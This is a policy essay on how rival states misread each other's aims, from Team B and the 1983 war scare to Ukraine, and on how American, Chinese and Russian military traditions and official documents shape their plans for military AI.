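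The panel's defenders are right on some points. The agencies had underestimated future missile numbers, and a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported that it was twice the American estimate. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat by pointing out mirror-imaging and other errors. Derek Leebaert, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Team B*, concedes that the panel made mistakes but claims that Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". That claim is hard to reconcile with Podvig's evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* considered outside review legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, but objected that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion.

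Soviet military writers did discuss winning a nuclear war, as Team B said. But a defence of the panel written ten years later, *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, inadvertently shows that this proves little about Soviet aims. It describes an American official who, when asked about emerging victorious from a nuclear war, answered that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. A Soviet marshal, like this official, could have planned to win such a war without wanting one. An American estimate reproduced in Nonproarchive's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023) found "both defensive and expansionist tendencies rooted in Russia's history". This is a fairer summary of that history, but it is little help in forecasting.

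Podvig writes that Team B influenced later official estimates, and that fear of a "window of vulnerability" opened the way for new American weapons, including the MX missile, the Trident II and the Strategic Defense Initiative. How much Team B contributed to these programmes is uncertain, because the growing Soviet force and the invasion of Afghanistan would have alarmed Americans anyway.

### RYaN and Able Archer, 1981 to 1983

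Soviet leaders also feared the American build-up. NATO was preparing to station new missiles in Western Europe, and its exercises were becoming larger and more realistic. In interviews published by the National Security Archive, former officials recalled satellite photographs that showed American missile silos standing close together with little protection. The Soviet high command reasoned that a country would build such exposed missiles only if it meant to fire them first. In Washington, the same vulnerability was a reason to fear a Soviet attack.

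In 1981, Soviet intelligence went on alert to look for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), finds that it was influenced by the Soviet leadership's memory of June 1941, when Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion.

KGB officers abroad looked for signs of a coming attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984–85 with 292 such signs, many of them concerning activity in and around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. The KGB also used a computer model with more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The model was supposed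 to identify unstable political situations in which the United States might strike. Its premise was that the United States was hostile, and it helped to estimate when that hostility would turn into war.

With so many indicators, some would almost always look alarming. If each of the 292 had an independent 1 percent chance of appearing on a quiet day for an innocent reason, at least one would appear on about 95 percent of quiet days. A full car park at the White House is nearly as likely during a budget crisis as before a war, so it does little to distinguish between them. Fischer adds that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting this information and relied heavily on East German intelligence.

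In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. Just after it ended, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) quotes this warning from a Soviet article, which also described how hard it had been that year to tell training from preparation for a large attack.

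NATO was not preparing to attack. Historians still disagree about how afraid Soviet leaders were and how close the exercise came to starting a war. Fischer thinks the alert reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. According to a CIA article published by the National Security Archive, Soviet fears of an American first strike, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane". One of the archive's documents records Soviet sources telling Jack Matlock, a Reagan adviser, about growing paranoia among officials in Moscow.

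Simon Miles, however, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Able Archer did not bring the superpowers to the brink of war. Much of the original story came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Later documents support his description of RYaN, but few Soviet records show what the leaders thought during the exercise itself. The Kremlin also exploited the scare at home. *Unredacted* (2014) reports that the KGB created 300 positions for RYaN, and that its chairman set up a new division in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer. The catalogue of 292 indicators also dates from after the exercise. RYaN may therefore have been considerably smaller and less organised in November 1983 than the later version that is well documented.

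There is good evidence that Soviet officials feared a surprise attack for years, but much weaker evidence that they nearly launched their own missiles during Able Archer. RYaN took up the time of hundreds of officers and created a risk, of unknown size, that a false alarm would reach frightened leaders in a crisis. One useful effect of the scare was that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, used it to try to change how Reagan thought about the Soviet Union.

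### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons but changed its position in 1971, and countries began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections. Soviet officials therefore had no right to inspect American laboratories to check what the United States had announced.

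Many of them believed the Americans were lying. They may have been mirror-imaging, since people concealing their own programme could easily imagine a rival doing the same. Soviet propaganda had also accused the United States of biological warfare since 1949. Leitenberg called all these accusations fabrications in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Officials who did not know they were false had heard for twenty years that Americans used such weapons.

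The United States made the mistake worse with a covert deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose research is summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". The destruction of the American stocks should have been a credible signal of American intentions, but a Soviet officer who trusted the planted reports would have thought it was staged.

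At the end of 1971, while the United States was destroying its biological weapons, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a major expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the programme violated it.

The Americans had stopped, so the Soviet belief was false. But that belief explains only part of the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a 65-year Soviet effort, which therefore began decades before Nixon's announcement. They think the American deception may have reinforced an existing belief and given the programme more impetus. The deception's effect may have been greatest on anthrax. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the two researchers' view that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they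 wrongly thought the Americans were making one.

People inside the programme also had their own reasons to keep it going. CISSM identifies a small group of scientists as instrumental in maintaining it, and scientists who depended on it would have had little reason to question reports of an American threat. Much of this history comes from interviews because the official records remain largely closed. A retired weapons scientist may prefer to remember that he was responding to the Americans, so the interviews could make the false belief seem more important than it was.

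The programme was expensive and deadly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. To hide the programme, the Soviet government had to lie for decades about its compliance with a treaty it had helped to write, which gave other governments good reason to distrust later Russian assurances.

### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

By early 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. Governments in Europe and the United States could see this, but they disagreed about whether President Vladimir Putin intended to invade, seize a smaller area or extract concessions by threatening war.

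Many Europeans assumed that Russian leaders would recognise that a war would be disastrous. The Moscow Times (2024) wrote that a large invasion had "just seemed too irrational", and that experts had argued the force was too small to take Kyiv and Kharkiv without massive losses. On 24 January 2022, a group of Ukrainian military experts described an attempt to capture most or all of the country as an adventure that could not succeed. In an unusual form of mirror-imaging, the experts analysed the military problem well but assumed that the Kremlin had done the same analysis.

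Governments also had political reasons for doubt. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, says France pursued a diplomatic solution until the last minute and stepped up its efforts as Russia's expansionist ambitions became clearer. Keiger, writing in the Spectator, blames Italian and German dependence on Russian oil and gas. He also points out that French intelligence rightly rejected British and American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which gave it reason to doubt another warning from the same countries. Intelligence agencies may also have told their governments what they wanted to hear.

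French military intelligence concluded that a large Russian invasion of Ukraine was unlikely, and France removed the agency's chief, General Éric Vidaud, within weeks of the attack, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. German assessments allowed for some Russian military action but ruled out a full-scale attack on Kyiv, according to Hvylya's *Eight hours before the invasion, Germany's spy chief flew into Kyiv*. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in the city when the invasion began, and Polish intelligence had to help him leave by road. The service's share of the blame is less clear, because Michaels, in *Caught off guard*, describes significant surprise among German policymakers but notes that intelligence officials say their warnings went unheeded.

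American and British agencies correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, credits them with detailed and accurate knowledge of the Kremlin's war plans. They also had physical evidence that was hard to explain as a bluff. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) reports that important units and large stocks of ammunition stayed in place after Zapad-21, a large exercise in September 2021. Satellite images later showed the support units needed to sustain an invasion arriving, and American officials worried about the distribution of medical supplies. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which lacked America's resources but had watched Russia closely for decades, warned that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February 2022.

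Tanks near the border were weak evidence of a planned invasion, because Russia would have sent them whether it wanted to invade Ukraine or only frighten it. Medical supplies and support units were stronger evidence, because a bluff has less need of them. Russia might have sent them to make a bluff more convincing, but each expensive preparation that was hard to notice made a bluff less likely.

The CIA and Britain's MI6 read Putin's intentions correctly but overestimated his army, assuming that Russia would quickly take over Ukraine. The sceptics, who had misjudged what Russia's leaders believed, were closer to the truth on this point, since the first invasion force failed badly, as The Moscow Times notes.

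The harm done by the European misjudgment is hard to estimate. Governments that believed the warning could have sent Ukraine weapons earlier, bought gas elsewhere and prepared for refugees. These steps would probably not have stopped Putin, who invaded even though the United States had publicly predicted the attack.

### Where cultural knowledge helped and where it failed

Pipes knew a great deal about Russian history, and Team B understood Soviet military writing better than some of the analysts it criticised. Cultural knowledge failed in this case because the panel used it to infer Soviet aims, when the same history could support opposing readings of them. The Soviet records that could have settled the question were unavailable at the time, but the panel could at least have treated its conclusion as one possibility among several.

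Soviet intelligence had the opposite problem. RYaN's designers drew on their own country's memory of 1941 and seem to have known too little about how their opponents made decisions. NATO had sixteen members in 1983, and its governments argued in public over where to put a few hundred missiles. Someone who understood this would have doubted that they could secretly agree on a surprise nuclear attack. In the biological weapons case, similar knowledge might have helped Soviet officials see why an American president would give up a weapon that his country did not need. But they believed false American reports over the evidence that he had done so, and scientists with a stake in the programme had no reason to correct the reports.

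Before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin and the few people around him expected Ukraine to collapse. An outsider who did not know this would naturally have found the plan absurd, and even vast experience of Russia was of limited use without information about this small group. American and British agencies had intelligence on the plans themselves, so they could set aside general expectations about how a cautious government would act.

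Observers exaggerated a rival's hostility in the first three cases and underestimated it in the fourth. We can't use these cases to estimate how often suspicion is wrong, because they are a biased sample. They are famous because somebody made a serious mistake, and few people write books about the times when analysts read a rival correctly and nothing happened.

Garthoff describes a little-noticed success. In 1961 American agencies studied the debates in secret Soviet military journals, which Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a spy in Moscow, had passed to the CIA. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not want a general war and did not think a Western attack was probable. No agency dissented, and the judgment appears to have been sound. Their estimate also implied that several hundred intercontinental missiles would satisfy Soviet needs, which was badly wrong.

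## How do American, Chinese and Russian military traditions shape their plans for AI?

Following a rival's military debates is easier now than it was in the early 1960s, when Oleg Penkovsky passed Soviet military secrets to the West. Much of what Chinese and Russian officers write about military AI is available through a library subscription, and the Pentagon has released its own AI strategy except for some classified annexes. These texts are the best public record of what each military expects AI to do, but they vary in reliability because officers also write to win budgets and please their superiors.

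In a 2023 handbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, Farrell and Payne expected culture to shape military AI at three levels. Within one country, organizations such as an army and a navy may want different things from the same software. Countries differ too, and Farrell and Payne saw early signs that the United States, Russia and China were developing and using AI in their own ways. Internationally, scientists and groups of states may come to share ideas about what works and what is acceptable, so national approaches could also converge.

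Farrell and Payne described the AI of the early 2020s as a narrow intelligence that was very good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Armed forces now also use general-purpose language models. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) mention a Chinese combat vehicle that runs on a model from the company DeepSeek. They also write that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though nobody has confirmed what it did. Software that recognises tanks changes little about how forces are commanded, but a model that can draft a plan of attack raises the question of who decides, which military traditions answer differently.

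### Intelligentized warfare

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) is the fullest recent comparison of Chinese and Russian thinking on military AI. Puranen and Kukkola collected texts from January 2014 to October 2024, mostly from military journals, and for China also from academic books and the army's official newspaper. They coded the statements about AI in these texts, grouped the results into themes, and reduced the themes to "core assumptions", the shared beliefs about war on which the rest of a country's military thinking rests. They found six for China and seven for Russia, but they do not report how many texts support each one, so readers cannot tell whether an assumption reflects a near-consensus or the opinion of a few prolific authors.

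Chinese military theorists took from Marxism the idea that war changes when material conditions change. A textbook from China's National Defence University paraphrases Friedrich Engels on this point, and Mao Zedong wrote that military activity, however creative, always depends on objective conditions. Chinese authors usually divide history into the ages of cold weapons such as swords, hot weapons such as guns, mechanized warfare and informatized warfare. In informatized warfare, the present form, armed forces use sensors, networks and precision weapons to paralyse the enemy's command system instead of destroying its whole army. The Chinese military expects AI to bring the next form, which it calls intelligentized warfare.

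Chinese officers who accept this theory see the change as happening to everyone, so they have little reason to debate whether China should take part. The theory also affects planning, because party and army leaders officially define the current form of warfare and name the region where they most need to prepare for war, at present Taiwan and the South China Sea. These two judgments are the basis of the guidelines for the whole People's Liberation Army (PLA). The latest guidelines still call the current form informatized, and official texts describe intelligentization as only beginning, without saying when it will be complete.

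Academic writers make bolder predictions. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng predicted in 2021 that AI would take over routine work such as intelligence analysis by 2030. They expected drones and small swarms to fight with less and less human supervision around 2050. In a distant final phase, artificial general intelligence would command entire formations and plan operations by itself.

Much of the Chinese case for autonomous weapons is economic. A drone needs no pressurised cockpit, and a force can copy its software instead of training another pilot. Chinese writers also note that machines do not get tired, afraid or angry. They expect AI to help commanders by sorting more sensor data than any staff could read. A commander would set a broad aim, and the system would offer several plans to choose from and develop. Some call this combination of human and machine "hybrid intelligence".

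Pang Hongliang, of the National Defence University, argued in 2018 that if robots do the fighting, wars will cost governments less money and lose them less public support, so governments will start them more readily. He expected advanced powers to use force more often against weaker ones, and thought great powers might fight limited wars with robots at sea or in deserts, far from cities. He was predicting how great powers in general would behave, not recommending that China behave this way.

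### The Russian debate on the character of war

Russian officers started from the same Marxist theory but no longer agree on a version of it. They distinguish the nature of war, which is always armed struggle for political ends, from its character, which is why, how and with what people fight in a given period. Soviet theorists attributed changes in the character of war to changes in production and technology. They counted three modern revolutions, based on mechanization, nuclear weapons and information technology.

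When the Soviet Union collapsed, rival theories replaced this official explanation. In the 2000s many Russian writers, strongly influenced by Western ones, expected the side with better information technology to win future wars with little direct contact between armies. Others later stressed psychological and covert methods, including what they called colour revolutions, popular uprisings that they regarded as a form of attack. Some claimed that information weapons could have effects similar to those of nuclear weapons. By 2022 armed combat was becoming less central to their definition of war.

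Russia then invaded Ukraine and had to fight a large conventional war, so its theorists have returned, at least for now, to the question of how to win one. Puranen and Kukkola add that the journals had never closely reflected official planning. While theorists wrote about wars of information, the Russian military kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and for nuclear deterrence.

Russian thinking about AI in command grew out of Soviet work on automated control systems, which followed rules that programmers had set in advance. Vasily Burenok, a leading Russian theorist of military AI, instead defines AI by its intuition, adaptability and ability to learn. According to the NATO Defense College, he had earlier led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation, an idea that later entered Russian doctrine. His career shows one way a military tradition survives a change of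 technology, as the same experts and institutes take up the new subject and bring their old concerns with them.

Some Russian authors write that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. That range is wide enough to suggest a guess more than a measurement. Russian writers are unusually worried about nuclear deterrence, because they fear AI could help an enemy kill the country's leaders or destroy its missiles before Russia could retaliate. They also think a state that depends on foreign technology cannot remain a sovereign great power.

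Russia is far from that kind of independence. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reports that Russia relies heavily on China for AI-enabled weaponry because sanctions and the emigration of programmers have held back its own work. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for domestic AI in comprehensive automated military management systems. Russian troops in Ukraine use more modest tools. Grantland and colleagues describe Glaz, a program that extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates artillery fire.

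### Where Chinese and Russian expectations differ

Arranged by subject, Puranen and Kukkola's findings look like this:

| Subject | Chinese texts | Russian texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Machines do more of the fighting and eventually need no supervision | Much the same, though autonomous combat robots may take 10 to 15 years to develop |
| Command | Officers and AI reach decisions together | AI supports the officers who decide |
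| Organization | Changing groups of people and small machines replace large units and platforms | Few writers discuss it |
| Information | Each side tries to think faster than the other and to disrupt the thinking of its commanders | Superiority in information, before or early in a war, opens the way for air and ground forces |
| Balance of power | China could leap ahead of the United States | AI is a cheap answer to a stronger opponent, and also a threat |
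| Nuclear deterrence | Not a core assumption | AI could make a disarming first strike possible |
| Sovereignty | Not a core assumption | Russia needs its own AI to remain a great power |

Chinese and Russian writers also expect AI to matter in peacetime, through propaganda, cyber operations and psychological pressure. The Russians mostly fit these uses into existing theories of information warfare, while the Chinese expect a new kind of contest over how people think.

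Chinese authors generally describe AI as changing war itself, while Russian authors describe it as an important new tool. A Chinese theorist who believes that history moves in stages will look for the next one. But Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may also explain its optimism. Regardless of culture, a country that is catching up has reason to welcome a technology that could make its rival's aircraft carriers less valuable, while one that relies on an old nuclear arsenal for its status has reason to worry that the technology could make the arsenal vulnerable.

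The sources may also exaggerate the contrast. China has an official definition of its term for this form of warfare, and academics who write about intelligentization are elaborating a party line, while Russian authors have no such line to follow. Chinese thought may therefore seem unified and ambitious partly because of what Chinese officers are allowed to publish.

### The American strategy of January 2026

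Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The US Navy has since announced a plan for an "AI-first" fleet.

Hegseth's memorandum contains seven projects, each with a single leader who must show progress every month:

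- **Swarm Forge** brings combat units together with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the steps that lead to a strike.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up AI-enabled simulation.
- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
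- **Project Grant** is supposed to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure".
- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

Hegseth wanted users to see a first demonstration of each project within six months and the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. Hu and Sun expected AI to plan operations by itself only in the distant future, but Agent Network is meant to have AI help plan campaigns now.

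*A comparative analysis of the United States and China’s experience*, an article in a Russian journal, traces this confidence in technology through three "offsets". The United States relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on precision-guided missiles in the 1970s to preserve its military advantage. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy to keep that advantage through technologies such as autonomy and AI. Three similar choices in seven decades look like a habit, but a rich country with the world's leading technology companies would probably make such choices whatever its culture.

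Hegseth's memorandum contains much less theory about future war than the Chinese texts. He expects units to discover new ways of fighting by experimenting, and he threatens the funding of exercises that make no real use of AI. Adamsky found a similar pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Americans built new weapons well before they rethought how to use them. But a memorandum about buying and deploying software would not normally include a theory of war, and American researchers have produced such theories elsewhere. In one of them, Mosaic Warfare, many small, recombinable units replace a few expensive platforms. Chinese writers now describe something similar.

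Hegseth lists data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among America's advantages and says no other military can replicate it. *War Reimagined?* (2025), a conference paper on American strategic culture, observes that scholars have paid little attention to how the new plans relate to debates about military transformation during the war on terror. The connection matters because the Americans gathered much of this data while fighting insurgents who had no air force or navy, so it may be a poor guide to a war with China.

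American attitudes to the risks of military AI have changed faster than strategic culture is expected to change. Grantland and colleagues describe how, in 2023, the Biden administration ordered rigorous testing of AI models across the government and asked other states to make their military AI transparent and auditable. Less than three years later, Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wrote in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what people intend, but the memorandum does not define it. Most of the officers who had to carry out these instructions had served under both administrations, so their traditions can hardly explain the reversal. Both administrations also had the same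 rival, China, in mind.

### Do Western forces delegate while Chinese forces centralize?

American officers often describe mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it, as one of their main advantages. *How Culture Will Impact the AI Race*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, applies the idea to AI and argues that somebody still has to act on any opening that software finds. It claims that Western soldiers learn to use their initiative while Chinese soldiers learn to wait for orders, so AI will speed up Western forces but only give Chinese forces more data to pass upwards for approval.

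The argument is plausible, but the article supports it mainly with general remarks about Chinese society and scripted exercises. Its best example is Ukraine, where NATO-trained units have improvised faster than their Russian opponents. But that example also weakens the argument, because Ukraine's army, like Russia's, descends from the Soviet one. If a few years of training and war could change its habits, China's may be less fixed than the article suggests.

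The claim also confuses delegation from senior to junior officers with delegation from people to machines. An army may allow one freely while restricting the other.

Good evidence suggests that China centralizes authority among people, at least at the top. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, finds that Chinese doctrine itself prescribes mission command, but that Xi Jinping's concentration of power and insistence on party discipline obstruct it. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior leaders with substantial operational experience. By August, the Central Military Commission, which normally has seven members, consisted of only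 Xi and a disciplinary official who had never commanded troops in the field.

The Chinese army's own doctrine calls for more initiative, which suggests that the restriction comes at least partly from the present leadership and that a different leader could relax it. This evidence doesn't show whether a Chinese captain is allowed to change a plan in the middle of a battle.

Lim also examined what the PLA's newspaper prints about delegating decisions to machines. He searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number that explicitly reserved the final decision or the responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's stated reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

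That increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the number of articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, so the share insisting on human authority grew only a little. Keyword searches also measure only how often a phrase appears, and officers may not privately believe what their official newspaper prints. Lim acknowledges both limits. He does show that the institution has kept repeating this position while its interest in AI has grown.

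Other Chinese writing is less uniform. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found Chinese authors who expect AI and human officers to share command, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Wang Ronghui, a popular Chinese military writer quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity. American admirers of mission command make a very similar argument. Chinese researchers also hope for an AI "command brain", but the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes it as a distant prospect because of political risk, unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data.

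A leader who distrusts his generals might hand more decisions to software than one who trusts them. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul suggested in March 2026, in an article that Lim discusses, that China's leaders may turn to AI decision support to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. If so, the more centralized army could end up relying more on machines. Lim doubts this would work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to send up flattering reports, and the software would learn from those reports. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned officers against fabricating training results, so the leadership knows about the problem. False reports would do less harm to targeting systems, which rely mainly on sensor data.

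The American approach combines decentralization with central control. Hegseth praises small teams and competition over central planning, but he also gave the Pentagon's central AI office the power to release almost any of the department's data to cleared users, and told it to rank projects by speed and impact. His strategy mainly gives more freedom to people who build and buy software. A sergeant in combat may gain none, because a network that shows a distant general what the sergeant sees also lets the general give the sergeant orders.

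Mission command also requires competent leaders, mutual trust and shared understanding, according to army doctrine quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College. An army can lose these through poor training or rapid turnover. Researchers could compare the American and Chinese approaches more reliably if they knew how long each country's units wait for approval in similar exercises, but armed forces rarely publish such figures.

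Russian forces have adopted small, task-specific programs during the war in Ukraine, even though Russia is also supposed to fit the centralized pattern and T2COM describes its military culture as resistant to innovation from below. According to Grantland and colleagues, Russian forces had also begun collecting battlefield data on a large scale by 2025 to improve their tactics. Years of combat seem to have pushed them to adapt in ways that observers would not have expected from their peacetime habits.

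### National tradition or convergence?

*Orchestrating Power* (2025), an article by scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that cultural differences plausibly explain why the United States leads in digital technology, why China is its main rival and why Russia lags behind. It relies on surveys that place countries on two scales, one from individualism to collectivism and the other from fixed to flexible outlooks. The United States, China and Russia each fall into a different cultural type on these scales.

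With only three countries and three types, however, almost any ranking could be made to fit. The article also cites the gap between eastern and western Germany, which persists more than thirty years after reunification, as a sign that culture matters more than institutions. But the two halves shared a culture until 1945 and then lived under different institutions for four decades, so any difference in their habits now probably comes from institutions. The article also explains success in technology, not what armed forces plan to do with it.

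There is considerable evidence for convergence. Kania (2025) writes that the PLA has traditionally based its theories of command on lessons from the American and other NATO militaries, though it now sees AI as an opportunity to challenge their dominance. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese and Russian authors both take American command networks as their baseline, particularly a project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The PLA appears to be building a similar network. *A comparative analysis* describes the American military as the PLA's key benchmark and Chinese planners as afraid of falling a generation behind. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* examines Chinese procurement notices from 2023 and 2024, which included requests for decision support and data fusion. American planners want both as well.

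The followers also influence each other. Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the researcher Julian Nocetti believes he was responding to the national AI plan that China had just published. *Informaatiosodasta älysotaan*, an earlier Finnish study by Puranen, argues that American and Chinese views of future war now significantly influence how others see it.

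Some similarities would exist without any copying. Every modern force collects more video and radar data than its analysts can read, so every force wants software to sort it. Drones are cheaper than pilots in any political system. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from imitation and how much from facing the same problems. Chinese authors frequently refer to American projects, which shows that at least some of it is imitation.

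France, a smaller power, helps separate the two explanations. Grantland and colleagues report that it created a defence AI agency in 2024 and plans to invest €2 billion in the field by 2030. France uses AI for jamming and maritime surveillance, as other countries do, but it stands out for insisting on its own suppliers, and has an agreement with the French company Mistral for models and software. This fits a country that built its own nuclear deterrent and has long disliked depending on Washington. But Russian writers also demand technological sovereignty, and Russia's political system is very different from France's. Both countries may simply be reacting to American dominance in technology.

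On this evidence, the three large powers have converged on most of what they want to buy, and their traditions do more to explain how they justify military AI and whom they trust to run it. Chinese writers present AI as a stage of history, Russian writers connect it with deterrence and sovereignty, and Hegseth expects competition between small teams to produce the answers. Even these differences may come as much from each country's wealth, rank and recent wars as from inherited beliefs.

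Puranen and Kukkola expect Chinese and Russian thinking to change if American views of AI change, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has since changed American policy sharply. If writers in Chinese and Russian journals begin to recommend rapid deployment and a higher tolerance for faulty systems, that will suggest that imitation is stronger than tradition. If writers in the PLA's newspaper keep insisting on the commander's responsibility and Russian authors keep worrying about a disarming strike, that will be evidence for tradition.

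## How do the United States and China read each other's military AI?

Congress requires the American government to publish part of its assessment of China. The Pentagon has had to report on the Chinese military every year for twenty-five years, and the intelligence agencies report on threats worldwide. Chinese officials publish less about how they judge American weapons, so much of the evidence for the Chinese view comes from journal articles by officers, engineers and academics. The comparison is uneven because an American threat assessment gives the agreed view of several agencies, while a Chinese engineer may speak only for himself, within the limits the party sets.

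### What Washington says about Chinese aims

The Department of War published *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) in December 2025. The report's summary describes the PLA as a key part of "China's ambition to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation". In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its Annual Threat Assessment that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

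Statements like these rest on very different kinds of evidence, which neither document clearly separates:

| Statement | Source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese unmanned systems sold as using AI mostly still need people to set their targets or steer them | Department of War | Capabilities |
| Chinese language models have narrowed the gap with the leading American ones | Department of War | Capabilities |
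| China expects AI to bring the next revolution in military affairs | Department of War | Chinese texts |
| The PLA's revised strategy shows growing comfort with escalation | Department of War | Chinese texts about a secret document |
| China aims to become the global AI leader by 2030 | U.S. Intelligence Community | No stated source, but close to a goal that China published in 2017 |
| China wants to displace the United States as the most powerful nation | Department of War | An interpretation of the Communist Party's ideology |

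American judgments about Chinese capabilities are the least alarming. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese companies displayed truck-mounted drone launchers and a model of a two-seat fighter meant to control unmanned wingmen. The Department of War concluded that the AI in such systems was either promised for the future or limited to a modest function in a narrow task. It was more concerned about hackers linked to the Chinese state, who had already used AI to study networks and trick people into giving them access.

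Judgments from Chinese texts are harder to check because China keeps its military strategic guidelines secret. The Department of War believes that the Central Military Commission began revising them in late 2022, and it infers the changes from what PLA authors have published since. These authors want the armed forces to take the initiative and shape the situation around China's borders instead of waiting to respond to threats. The Department points out that China has taken a more assertive posture around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which gives the inference some support. Its claim about escalation is weaker because it relies partly on the PLA's preference for long-range precision strikes, a preference American forces have shared for decades.

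The summary is also more alarming than the chapters it summarizes. In the summary, the Department tells Congress that China's top military strategy focuses on overcoming the United States through "national total war", which will remind most readers of the world wars. Twelve pages later, the Department explains that Chinese officers use the phrase to mean mobilizing a whole country's resources to resist a strong enemy, and that they probably still want to limit the political aims of such a war.

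China's leaders say openly that they want "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" by 2049, with more influence abroad and a "world-class" military. But "world-class" could mean equal to the best or better than all others. An analyst who reads this goal as a plan to displace the United States has to assume something about the party's ambitions. That assumption may be correct, and the PLA's practice of measuring itself against American forces gives it some support. Still, Team B made a similar inference in 1976 when it used Russian history and Soviet doctrine to judge Soviet aims, and the Pentagon's report does not explain why the more modest interpretation is wrong.

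The Department of War writes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, have no fixed timeline, and would prefer to gain Taiwan without force. These statements can both be true because the first is about the PLA's capability and the second is about the leaders' plans, but people easily confuse the two. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, a war game that members of Congress played in 2026 opened with a huge Chinese exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, though the players began unsure whether Beijing wanted to coerce, blockade or invade the island.

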